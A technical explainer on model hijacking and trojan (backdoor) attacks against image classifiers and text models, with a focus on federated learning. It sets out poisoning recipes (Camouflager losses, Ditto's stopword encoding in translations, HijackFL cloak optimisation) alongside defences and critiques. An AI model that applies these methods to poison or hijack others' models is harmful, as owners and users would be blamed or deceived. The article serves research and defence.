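# Model hijacking in federated learning and neural network trojans: how they work and why detectors miss them

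## Federated learning, trojans and hijacking: the basic ideas

Model hijacking and neural network trojans are attacks on machine-learning models. In a hijacking, an attacker makes someone else's model perform a second task that the attacker chooses, while the model still does the job its owner built it for. A trojan, often called a backdoor in the literature, is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until an input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Both attacks usually begin during training, when a model takes in data or computation from people its owner cannot fully check. Federated learning, in which many parties train one shared model without pooling their data, gives attackers more opportunity because the party in charge never sees the data.

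### How a classifier learns

Most experiments on these attacks use image classifiers. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats. For each photograph, the model returns a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability.

The network that computes those probabilities has two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Its early layers break the image into edges, and its later layers respond to more complex features of the object (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022, *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*). The final layer turns the feature vector into class probabilities. Two images with nearly the same feature vector therefore get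 nearly the same probabilities, even if they look nothing alike to a person.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the millions. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the training examples. A common choice, cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Because the loss covers only the training examples, the model's response to an image unlike any of them is largely a by-product of training, which leaves room for a second behaviour.

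### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for data stored on people's phones, such as photographs and typed messages. Each phone acts as a client. In a round of training, clients train copies of the model locally and upload only the resulting changes, which a server combines into the global model.

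1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with, and returns the difference. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the global model and begins the next round.

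Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's step as

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × Σ (Lᵢ(t+1) − G(t)), summing over i = 1, …, m

Here G(t) is the global model's weights at round t, and G(t+1) is its weights after the round. The system has n clients, of which the server selected m for this round. For each selected client i, Lᵢ(t+1) is the local model it ends up with, so the term in brackets is that client's update. The global learning rate, η (eta), sets how far the global model moves in one round.

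Suppose the server selects ten of 100 clients. With η = 1, the global model moves a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models. With η = n/m = 10, that average replaces the old global model, so each selected client supplies a tenth of the new one. The original algorithm of McMahan and colleagues differs slightly, weighting each client by the number of examples it holds. Any such formula for combining updates is called an aggregation rule.

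Averaging the weights of two neural networks often doesn't produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit recognisers trained on separate samples of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same global model.

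Those samples came from one common pool, however, and real clients' data do not. A phone holds whatever its user photographs or types. One client of the photograph classifier may have thousands of pictures, nearly all of cats, and another may have a dozen pictures of cars in snow. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average loss would equal the overall loss in expectation. Otherwise, McMahan and colleagues point out, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall one. Honest clients therefore push the weights in different directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe local models that overfit, drift away from the global model and score poorly on their own, with weights that differ markedly from one another; averaging balances these differences out. This variation makes attacks harder to detect, because an unusual update may come from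 an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

### Four attacks on one classifier

An attacker who only wants the photograph classifier to fail can add enough cars labelled "cat" and cats labelled "aeroplane" to the training data to lower its overall accuracy. This is called untargeted poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classes it as an "availability" attack because it makes a model useless to everyone. In an early example from 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail as spam. An owner who watches the usual accuracy figures will normally notice such an attack.

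A trojan barely changes those figures. For example, an attacker might train a classifier to label a car with a racing stripe as a bird, but every other car as a car. The stripe is the trigger, though a trigger can also be a small patch of pixels that the attacker pastes onto the image, as in some of the first trojan papers of 2017. To use a patch, the attacker has to tamper with both the training and the picture, and Vassilev and colleagues treat control over both as the defining feature of the attack. The stripe fits that description less well because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress, a trigger that occurs naturally in a scene needs no editing of the picture, and an innocent user can set it off.

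An adversarial example changes only the input and leaves the model untouched. The attacker adjusts the pixels of one car photograph, perhaps too slightly for a person to see, until the model classifies it as "bird". According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an adversarial example exploits the existing boundaries between a classifier's classes, while a trojan shifts them.

The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. It acknowledges that a patch which reliably causes misclassification might be evidence of either. The model might also be badly trained and keep getting one class wrong. False alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout the programme, even though the organisers tried to make their test models accurate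 and resistant to adversarial examples.

Hijacking gives the attacker a working second model. Suppose the attacker wants the photograph classifier to read handwritten digits. The attacker first fixes a code, in which "aeroplane" stands for 0, "car" for 1 and so on through the ten classes, and then gets the model to follow it. When the attacker submits a picture of a 1, the model returns "car", which the attacker translates back to 1. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021), the first paper on the attack, limits the hijacking task to at most as many labels as the original task has. It describes two harms. The model's owner may have to answer for an illegal or unethical service that the model provides without the owner's knowledge, and the attacker gets free hosting for the second model. The second harm looks modest beside the first,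 since the paper quotes hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour.

The categories overlap. Salem and colleagues regard a trojan as a special case of hijacking, in which the second task is to give one label whenever the trigger appears. A model hijacked to classify digits must do more, because it has to tell ten of them apart. Hijacking is defined by the service the attacker gets from the model, however the attacker gets it, so it doesn't always require changing the model. In *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) obtained a second task from a federated model by altering only the images they submitted to it, which is the method of adversarial examples.

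### Who attacks, and what the defender can see

Wang and colleagues list three ways outsiders get access to a model's training: an owner short of data takes it from a third party, an owner short of computing power outsources the training, and an owner without expertise downloads a finished model. Federated learning adds a fourth route, through the clients that take part in training. The defender can inspect different things in each case, and this determines which defences are possible.

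| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the defender can usually examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Some training examples, sometimes their labels | The training data, the training run and the finished weights |
| Client in federated learning | Its own data, its local training and the update it sends | Clients' updates, or only their sum; the global model's weights; no client's data |
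| Outside trainer | The whole training run, including the code | The finished weights, and any data the defender supplied |
| Distributor of ready-made weights | The weights and the network's design | The weights and the design, seldom the training data |
| Any of these, where the model sits behind a hosted service | As above | Answers to the defender's own queries |

A data supplier may contribute a large share of the examples but has no say in how the owner trains on them. A malicious client controls only a small part of the training but, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out, controls that part fully. It can choose its data, change its training procedure, edit the weights before sending them and behave differently from round to round. It cannot change the aggregation rule or the other clients' training.

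The table entry "or only their sum" refers to secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without reading any single one. This is useful because an update can leak information about the private data used to compute it. But the protocol also prevents the server from tracing a suspicious update to its sender.

When a model comes from an outside trainer or distributor, the recipient often has only the weights to inspect. Reese and colleagues built TrojAI around this situation because organisations commonly acquire models with little or no access to the original training data. They add that training in-house does not remove the risk of trojans, because nobody can check every example in a dataset gathered from the web.

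It is less clear how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. They describe only three documented cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples on the file-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from outside submissions after release, as federated models can. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe federated models as training continuously throughout deployment, which gives a malicious client repeated chances to be selected.

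### Measuring an attack and a detector

An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs for the original task. Attack success rate measures how well the hidden behavior works. For a trojan, it is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, so if the model labels 970 of 1,000 striped cars as "bird", the rate is 97%. For a hijacking, it is accuracy on the hijacking task, compared with a baseline of guessing, which is about 10% for ten equally common digits.

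Detectors need a different measure, AUC (area under the curve). A trojan detector typically gives each model a suspicion score, and AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The detector ranks three of the four trojaned-clean pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. TrojAI first scored its entrants by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and found that teams were spending their effort on adjusting probabilities. Reese and colleagues report that the programme then switched to AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

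AUC also does not show how many alarms will be false once a defender picks a cut-off and starts rejecting models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On a test collection that is half trojaned, as TrojAI's roughly was, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in a thousand carries a trojan, the same detector raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

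### Why ordinary testing does not reveal either attack

Before releasing a model, an owner normally measures its accuracy on held-back examples of the original task. This test catches untargeted poisoning but is unlikely to reveal a trojan or a hijacking, because the held-back photographs contain few striped cars, if any, and no handwritten digits. In one experiment by Salem and colleagues, a hijacked photograph classifier read digits with over 99% accuracy and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on its original task, a drop easily mistaken for chance variation between training runs. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) similarly reports that federated models with trojans perform well on the main task and behave maliciously only under specific conditions.

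Testing for the trigger directly would work only if the owner knew what it was, because there are too many possibilities to try. A patch of three by three pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁶⁵ forms even at a fixed position in the picture, and a trigger need not be a patch. With hijacking, the owner would also have to guess which task the attacker chose.

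## Hijacking a model through its training data

In the original hijacking attack, the attacker needs only a way to add examples to someone else's training set. Salem and colleagues, who presented the attack at the NDSS security conference in 2022, assumed that the attacker doesn't know the design of the owner's network or how the owner trains it. The attacker collects examples of the second task, gives them labels from the original task and adds them to the owner's data. The training loss treats both kinds of example alike, so the network learns both tasks.

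The labels follow a fixed mapping between the classes of the two tasks, such as "aeroplane" for 0 and "car" for 1. Any mapping works if the attacker uses it consistently. Salem and colleagues paired the classes in order, first with first and so on, ignoring what they meant.

The simplest version adds the second task's images to the training set unchanged, and it works best. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with added handwritten digits classified about 99.5% of new digits correctly. But anyone who looks through that training set will see thousands of grey digits among the aeroplanes and frogs.

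### The Camouflager

To hide the digits, Salem and colleagues built the Camouflager, a network that redraws each hijacking image to look like one of the owner's. It is an encoder-decoder: encoders compress images into lists of numbers, and a decoder draws a new image from those numbers. One encoder takes the hijacking image x_h, say a handwritten 3. Another takes a cover image x_o, say a photograph of a frog, from a set the attacker has gathered to resemble the owner's data. The decoder combines the two into a camouflaged image x_c. Training the Camouflager minimises

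L = ‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

where the bars measure the total absolute difference between two lists of numbers, and F(x) is the feature vector of image x. The first term, the visual loss, compares pixels and keeps the result looking like the frog. The second, the semantic loss, compares features and pulls the result towards the 3.

The attacker can't see the owner's feature extractor, so Salem and colleagues took theirs, F, from MobileNetV2, a ready-made image network. The disguised digits still hijacked networks of three other designs, which suggests that features learned by one network carry over to others.

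The two-part loss works less well when the hijacking images resemble the cover images, because the resulting image keeps too many of the cover's features. In these cases, the attack subtracts a third term, ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖, from the loss to push the image's features away from the cover's. With this "adverse semantic loss", the success rate for classifying faces through a CIFAR-10 model rose from 65.7% to 73.7%.

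The attacker also has to run every later query through the Camouflager. When Salem and colleagues gave the hijacked models plain digits, accuracy was around 10%, the same as random guessing. So even an owner who correctly suspected that the hidden task was digit reading would not detect it by testing with ordinary digits.

### How well the original attack worked

The experiments combined CIFAR-10 with MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities. The CelebA task sorts faces by three yes-or-no attributes (heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile), which gives eight classes.

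| Original task | Hijacking task | Clean accuracy (change from a clean model) | Attack success, camouflaged | Attack success, undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 89.2% (−0.5 points) | 99% | 99.5% |
| CelebA | MNIST | 81.6% (+1.2 points) | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 85.9% (−3.8 points) | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% (+3.8 points) | 56.8% | 86.8% |

Salem and colleagues attribute the gains on the face task to regularisation, because the extra data kept the model from fitting its own examples too closely. Disguising the hijacking data barely reduced the attack's success for digits but greatly reduced it for photographs hidden among faces.

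The attack achieved these results by adding 40,000 camouflaged images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For digits, 10,000 would have worked as well, but halving the number of camouflaged faces cut the success rate from 73.7% to 63.2%.

The camouflaged images also had visible artifacts, and *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that a person could still make out the digits in them. The labels could give the attack away too. Because the attack pairs hijacking and cover images at random, the frog that hides a 3 goes into the training set labelled "cat", and most of the other camouflaged images are also mislabelled. Salem and colleagues measured how closely the images resembled the owner's, which does not show whether the labels are right. Zhang and colleagues concede that manual inspection could catch mismatched labels. They suggest choosing cover images that a classifier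 already gets confidently wrong, since people find many of those hard to label as well.

### Blame and free computing

Salem and colleagues call the owner's exposure to blame an accountability risk. In their examples, an attacker turns a harmless public classifier into a face recogniser for pornographic films or a tool that guesses people's sexuality from their faces. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model need not perform the hidden task well, because a single successful case might be enough to incriminate the owner.

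That may overstate the danger. A model hijacked with the Camouflager can only guess at inputs the Camouflager hasn't processed. An accuser would therefore have to produce the Camouflager to show that the service exists, which would be strong evidence of tampering. The papers describe the harm in hypothetical scenarios and report no real case.

Salem and colleagues call the attacker's free hosting "parasitic computing". The saving is doubtful for a small image classifier, because the attacker must train the Camouflager and run it on every query. Reusing a Camouflager reduces this work somewhat. One built for CIFAR-10 also hijacked a classifier for the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, and the hijacked classifier recognized digits with 99.5% accuracy. Predictions from language models are worth more to an attacker. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) cite a commercial price of $5 per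 1,000 text records for predictions.

### Hiding the answer in a translation

Si and colleagues extended hijacking to models that generate text. The Camouflager's method does not transfer easily to text, because changing a word may alter the meaning of a sentence, while a slight change to a pixel can go unnoticed. They therefore left the inputs alone and hid the second task's answer in the output. A sentence has many acceptable translations, and the choice among them can encode that answer.

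Suppose the attacker wants an English-to-German translator to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. In the attack, called Ditto, the attacker prepares the training data as follows.

1. The attacker divides 232 German stopwords, very common words such as "der" and "aber", into a "positive" list and a "negative" list.
2. A public translator turns labelled English reviews into German.
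3. A language model that predicts missing words swaps in or inserts stopwords from the list matching each review's label. It keeps the edits that best combine closeness to the original translation with a high share of listed words.
4. The attacker adds the reviews and their doctored translations to the translator's training data.

Later, the attacker submits an ordinary review and counts the listed words in the translation, giving rarer ones more weight. The attacker takes the list with the higher score as the answer.

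The hijacked translator judged 84.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 94.4% for a similar model trained only for that job. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 28.5 to 28.2. The translator sorted news stories into four topics with 93.3% accuracy, and a hijacked summariser judged about 90% of film reviews correctly. The attack was weakest on GPT-2, an early language model that continues a text freely. Its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

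Ditto needed a much smaller share of the training data than the image attack. The 63,450 doctored reviews made up about 1.4% of the translation model's training examples, but with a tenth as many, the attacker's results were little better than guessing. At the setting Si and colleagues used, the edits changed 55% of the words. In a question about which half of the dragonfly is worse, for example, "the" became "that" and "is" became "becomes". More editing raised attack success but made the translations worse.

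Zhang and colleagues hid text tasks in image classifiers. Their network, the Blender, mixes the features of a sentence into a cover photograph. Classifiers hijacked with 5,000 such images sorted Chinese news into five topics with 94–95% accuracy and predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with 65–68% accuracy. Even a text model trained on the full set of reviews did at most four percentage points better on the ratings.

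### Supplying the whole training run or the whole dataset

Some later attacks assume an attacker with far more control. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) considers one who trains the model on the owner's behalf or uploads a finished model for others to download. This attacker doesn't need to disguise the hijacking examples, because nobody else sees them.

CAMH adds an extra layer after the classifier's output and trains it with the rest of the network. The attacker then keeps this layer secret and releases the model without it. If the released model gives scores for ten classes, for example, the attacker feeds those scores into the secret layer, which converts them into scores for 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker also adds an optimised noise pattern to each hijacking image to bring the two tasks' data closer together.

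He et al. report accuracy as a share of what a clean model achieves on the same task. The hijacked models kept at least 97% of that accuracy on their original tasks. A ten-class model for reading house numbers recognised the 43 classes of traffic sign with 85% of a dedicated model's accuracy. A model for reading handwritten digits reached only 63.5%, or 73.3% with a larger network. The method depends on seeing the scores for all classes, because the top class alone would give the secret layer too little information.

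*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attack on people who train on someone else's distilled dataset. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images that still teach a network much of what the full set would. The attacker first disguises the hijacking images with a network trained on the same visual and semantic losses as the Camouflager. Distillation then cuts the disguised images into patches, picks the most realistic ones and tiles four into each synthetic image. A final step adjusts the synthetic images so that training on them changes a network's weights in nearly the same way, from start to finish, as training on the full disguised set.

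With 50 images per class, or 500 in all for a ten-class task, attack success exceeded 96% on ten-class tasks and 64% on 100-class tasks. These images are the victim's entire training set, so the result doesn't show that poisoning a small share of the training data is enough. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.52 points of a model trained on an unpoisoned distilled set, but both models' accuracy was low by ordinary standards. One hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier scored 68%, while the clean classifier of Salem and colleagues, trained on the full dataset, reached 89.7%.

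### What happened when the researchers tried defences

He and colleagues tested no defence. The others tried methods that mostly came from work on trojans or ordinary poisoning.

| Check | Tested by | Effect on the hijacking | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up every query image with a denoising network | Salem and colleagues | Success fell to 11% for digits and 18% for faces | Clean accuracy fell by 37 to 42 points |
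| Reject queries with unusually certain or uncertain answers | Salem and colleagues | Clean and camouflaged images overlapped | Many false alarms |
| Discard training images far from the average for their label | Zhang and colleagues | Success fell almost to guessing | About 15% of clean accuracy; needs trusted data |
| Drop isolated examples during training (EPIC) | Zhang and colleagues | Success fell, but the attack usually still worked | Incomplete protection |
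| Flag sentences containing out-of-place words (ONION) | Si and colleagues | Caught 77% of doctored translations | Also flagged 51% of clean ones |
| Overlay other images and watch for answers that stay fixed (STRIP) | Shi and colleagues | Clean and hijacking images overlapped | Looks for triggers, which this attack lacks |
| Limit and blur each example's influence on training (DPSGD) | Shi and colleagues | Success fell only under strict settings | Clean accuracy collapsed with it |
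| Mix in real training data | Shi and colleagues | Little change up to 50% real data, a sharp fall above 70% | Removes most of the benefit of a distilled set |

The filter that compares each training image with the average for its label did best, perhaps because it can detect the mismatch between image and label that camouflage leaves.

Si and colleagues conclude that Ditto can bypass ONION, but their figures make this uncertain. Even at the most lenient setting they tested, only about 14,500 of the 63,450 doctored translations would survive the filter. In a separate test with 15,863 of them, the attack's success rate reached only 61%. Filtering would also remove half of the clean data, which raises the share of poison in what remains, and they did not retrain a translator to see which effect is larger. An owner with millions of sentence pairs might accept losing that much clean data.

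### Access and the number of classes

A classifier that returns only a label cannot give more distinct answers than it has classes. Salem and colleagues tried to get around this limit with two queries per image, the first to find a group of classes and the second, marked with a coloured square, to pick one class from the group. The success rate fell below 30%. Their face experiments seem to conflict with the limit, since the face task has eight classes and the digits need ten, and the paper does not explain how ten digits were represented with eight classes. CAMH avoids the limit by using all the class scores, and Ditto avoids it because a sentence has room for many hidden labels.

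The attacker's need to influence training is harder to avoid. Salem and colleagues named federated learning as a natural setting for their attack, but when Li and colleagues tested hijacking through poisoned data in that setting, it performed poorly.

The attack in *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) requires no access to training. The attacker collects the model's scores or internal features for a few labelled examples of the hijacking task, then gives each new input the label of the example whose scores or features are closest. Used this way, a network trained to recognise emotions identified 40 people who were not in its training data with over 60% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The hijacking task can have more classes than the original task, although accuracy fell as the ratio of hijacking classes to original classes grew. As defences, Ghorbel and colleagues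 propose using smaller networks, which have less spare capacity, or training the model to unlearn the hijacking task, which requires the owner to know what that task is.

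## Hijacking a federated model without changing it

A client in federated learning controls its own training data, so it could try the poisoning attack that Salem and colleagues used on ordinary models. When Li and colleagues tried this in 2024, the finished global model could hardly perform the attacker's second task. They then designed HijackFL, in which the malicious client trains honestly and does not tamper with the global model. The server sends a copy of the model to every selected client, and the attacker uses its copy to compute patterns. When these patterns are blended into pictures of digits, the model sorts the pictures correctly.

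### Why the poisoned updates washed out

In the experiments, 50 clients trained a model over 200 rounds, and the server averaged updates from five clients in each round. The poisoning attacks took place at round 150. Li and colleagues tried plain hijacking images and images disguised by a network like the Camouflager. They ran each version again with model replacement, which multiplies the malicious update by five to cancel the server's division by five.

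All four attacks left the final model with around 10% accuracy on handwritten digits when the network was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and the original task was CIFAR-10. The digit task had nine classes, so guessing would score about 11%. Across all networks and datasets, the poisoning attacks scored between 5% and 22%.

The second task faded because 50 rounds of honest training followed. Honest clients measure their loss only on photographs, so nothing in their training preserves the ability to read digits, and each round moves the weights further from the values that supported it. The poisoning was also conspicuous, because the global model's accuracy on its original task dipped at round 150. Accuracy recovered as honest updates arrived, but some of the damage lasted to the end. A MobileNet-V2 network trained on 100 kinds of object reached 44.7% clean accuracy without an attack,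 but only 29.9% after the enlarged update with disguised digits.

These baselines are weaker than a determined attacker would be. Li and colleagues report that the server received only honest updates after round 150. But with five of 50 clients selected per round, the attacker would expect to be selected about five more times before training ended. Poisoning each time, or close to the last round, might have preserved more of the second task. The experiment shows that the effect of one poisoned round fades, not that poisoning cannot hijack a federated model.

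### Computing the cloaks

HijackFL avoids the problem by putting the second task into the queries. Late in training, the global model changes little from one round to the next. An image that the attacker has altered to get a certain answer from the round-150 copy will therefore often get the same answer from the final model, a property called transferability.

The attacker computes one pattern, called a cloak, for each class of the hijacking task. Applying a cloak δ to an image x means taking a weighted average of the two, pixel by pixel:

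x ⊕ δ = αx + (1 − α)δ

In the main experiments α was 0.5, so half the value of every pixel came from the cloak. Li and colleagues call the perturbations slight but concede that cloaked images may look noticeably different from the owner's.

Suppose the attacker wants the class "bird" to stand for the digit 1. A cloaked 1 should then produce a feature vector that the model's final layer classifies as "bird". To find such a vector, the attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the local copy of the model gives "bird" a probability of about 99%. That image's feature vector is the anchor feature for "bird". The attacker then adjusts the cloak until cloaked 1s have features close to the anchor.

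On its own, this procedure tends to produce a cloak that is too strong. The model answers "bird" to anything wearing the cloak, whichever digit lies underneath, and the attacker learns nothing about a new image. Li and colleagues therefore reserve one original class as a "negative" class with an anchor of its own. Each cloak has to move its own digit towards the paired class and every other digit towards the reserved class. For hijacking class h, the attacker looks for the cloak δₕ that minimises

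D(Φ(xₕ ⊕ δₕ), Φ_y) + λ × D(Φ(xₒ ⊕ δₕ), Φ_y*)

Here xₕ is an image of class h, xₒ is an image of any other hijacking class, and Φ is the local copy's feature extractor. Φ_y is the anchor for the original class paired with h, and Φ_y* is the anchor for the reserved class. D is the straight-line distance between two feature vectors, and λ is the weight on the second term.

Li and colleagues give a flawed argument that this search reaches the best possible cloak. They reason that squared distance is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima. The distance is convex in the features, but the features depend on the cloak through a neural network, so the overall problem is not convex in the cloak. The evidence that the search works is experimental.

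### A worked example with three digits

Suppose the original task has four classes (aeroplane, car, bird and cat) and the attacker wants to recognise the digits 0, 1 and 2. The attacker reserves "cat" as the negative class, which leaves one class for each digit. (The example in the paper is inconsistent: it reserves a class that already stands for a digit.)

To pair digits with classes, the attacker runs 100 uncloaked images of each digit through the local copy of the model and counts how often it predicts each class for each digit. The figure of 100 is illustrative.

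| Digit shown | Aeroplane | Car | Bird | Cat (reserved, ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 25 | 10 |

The attacker takes the largest count first, which pairs 1 with "bird", and sets that row and column aside. The largest remaining count pairs 0 with "aeroplane". That leaves "car" for 2, although the model classified 2s as aeroplanes more often than as anything else. The attacker then computes three cloaks, one per digit.

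Later, the attacker wants to identify the digit in a new image. The attacker makes three copies, puts a different cloak on each and submits all three to the deployed model.

| Cloak applied | Aeroplane | Car | Bird | Cat (reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak for 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Cloak for 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Cloak for 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The highest probability outside the "cat" column is 0.81, for "car", so the attacker reads the image as a 2. The model assigned the image to the reserved class with both wrong cloaks, which is the purpose of the objective's second term.

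Classifying an image takes one query per cloak. Nine digit classes require nine queries per image, so classifying the 9,000 test digits in the CIFAR-10 experiment would take 81,000 queries. Reserving a class also lowers the maximum number of classes in the hijacking task from the number in the original task to one fewer.

### How well the cloaks transferred

Li and colleagues tested HijackFL with two original tasks, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of TinyImageNet, a collection of small object photographs. The hijacking tasks were MNIST digits and the ten most common classes of GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The attacker computed the cloaks at round 150 and used them on the model from round 200.

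| Original task | Hijacking task | Guessing | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Attack success, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, 9 classes | 11.1% | 92.75% | 59.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB, 9 classes | 11.1% | 75.45% | 50.60% |
| TinyImageNet | MNIST, 10 classes | 10% | 79.84% | 61.56% |
| TinyImageNet | GTSRB, 10 classes | 10% | 67.33% | 58.08% |

The paper also reports attacks on a third network, ShuffleNet-V2, but gives their success rates only in a chart. Clean accuracy cannot fall in any of these cases, because the attack doesn't change the model.

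All these rates are far above guessing, but the best is well short of the 99% that Salem and colleagues got by poisoning a single-party model with digits. The choice of network also matters. On the same pair of tasks, switching from ResNet-18 to MobileNet-V2 lowered the attacker's rate by more than 30 percentage points.

Li and colleagues computed cloaks at rounds 10, 50, 80, 100 and 150, and later cloaks generally worked better on the final model, as transferability would predict. An attacker can't choose when the server selects it, but it can measure the model's accuracy on its own photographs to judge whether training has nearly converged. All clients in these experiments held equal shares of the data, and the paper describes no test with the skewed data that real clients hold. Skewed data would probably make the attacker's locally trained copy less like the global model.

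Pairing each digit with the class the model already tended to predict for it usually helped. For traffic signs and CIFAR-10 on ResNet-18, this raised the success rate to 75.45%, from 43.85% when classes were paired in order. It made little difference in another setting, digits through TinyImageNet on ResNet-18. Success was highest when the original image supplied between 50% and 70% of each pixel's value. Below that range, too little of the digit remains for the model to recognise, and above it, the cloak is too faint to shift the features.

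More examples per hijacking class produced better cloaks. As Li and colleagues raised the number of traffic-sign classes from two to ten, success rose and then fell, peaking at around six or eight. They suspect this pattern comes from an interaction between the network and the difficulty of the original task, but they did not investigate it.

An attacker can also use the same copy of the model to compute a separate set of cloaks for each of several hijacking tasks. These sets don't interfere with one another, whereas tasks added by poisoning would, because they would all rely on the same weights.

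As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of HijackFL or a direct follow-up to it, so the figures above come only from one group's experiments with small images. More recent hijacking research has returned to poisoning the training data of a single model, as Shi and colleagues do with distilled datasets.

### Is an unaltered model hijacked?

Salem and colleagues introduced model hijacking as an attack that takes place before or during training. HijackFL does not alter training, so it falls outside that definition. It more closely resembles adversarial reprogramming, an older attack that Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein carried out on trained models in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018).

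Elsayed and colleagues took six networks trained on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, and kept their weights fixed. They put a small picture of a digit at the centre of a larger image and filled the border with a pattern called the adversarial program. The first ten ImageNet classes stood for the ten digits. They adjusted the border to raise the probability of the right class across many example digits. The same border worked for every digit, so each image needed only one query. The networks classified 95.0% to 97.5% of new digits correctly. With other borders, the networks counted squares almost perfectly and sorted CIFAR-10 photographs with 59% to 69% accuracy.

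A fixed border can make a deep network perform a new task because, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, nonlinear layers let the border and the digit interact, so the border can change how the network processes the digit. This wouldn't work in a linear model. Each class's score would be v·x + u·p, where x is the digit, p is the border, or program, and v and u are the model's weights for the two parts of the image. Changing p would add a constant to each score without changing how the model treats x.

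They also scrambled the pixels of the digits, which removed any visual resemblance to photographs, and accuracy stayed at about 97%. Training the network to resist adversarial examples made almost no difference either. Accuracy was lower on untrained networks with random weights, at between 10% and 45% on five of the six, although the sixth reached 93%. Englert and Lazic (2022) wrote in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that it was still largely a mystery when and why reprogramming is possible.

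Before HijackFL, researchers had already reprogrammed models without full access to them, either through queries alone or by first computing the program on a substitute model. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) did both in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*. This undercuts one of the two reasons Li and colleagues give for treating HijackFL as different from reprogramming, which is that reprogramming needs full access to the target model while HijackFL needs only an earlier version of it.

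The other reason is that HijackFL uses a separate cloak for each class. When Li and colleagues used a single cloak for all classes, success fell to between 11% and 12.5%, which they take as evidence that reprogramming performs unacceptably in their setting. The comparison is unfair. Elsayed and colleagues used much larger images, optimised the class probabilities directly and ran at least 60,000 optimisation steps for digits. Li and colleagues blended a cloak into 32 by 32 pixel images, matched features and ran 100 steps.

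The objection is therefore right that HijackFL's mechanism is a kind of reprogramming. Federated learning gives the attacker access by sending each client a nearly finished copy of the model. The experiments also provide evidence that the patterns still work after another 50 rounds of training by other people. HijackFL still counts as hijacking if the term means getting an unintended service out of someone else's model, but the owner has no damage to repair and would gain nothing from retraining on cleaner data.

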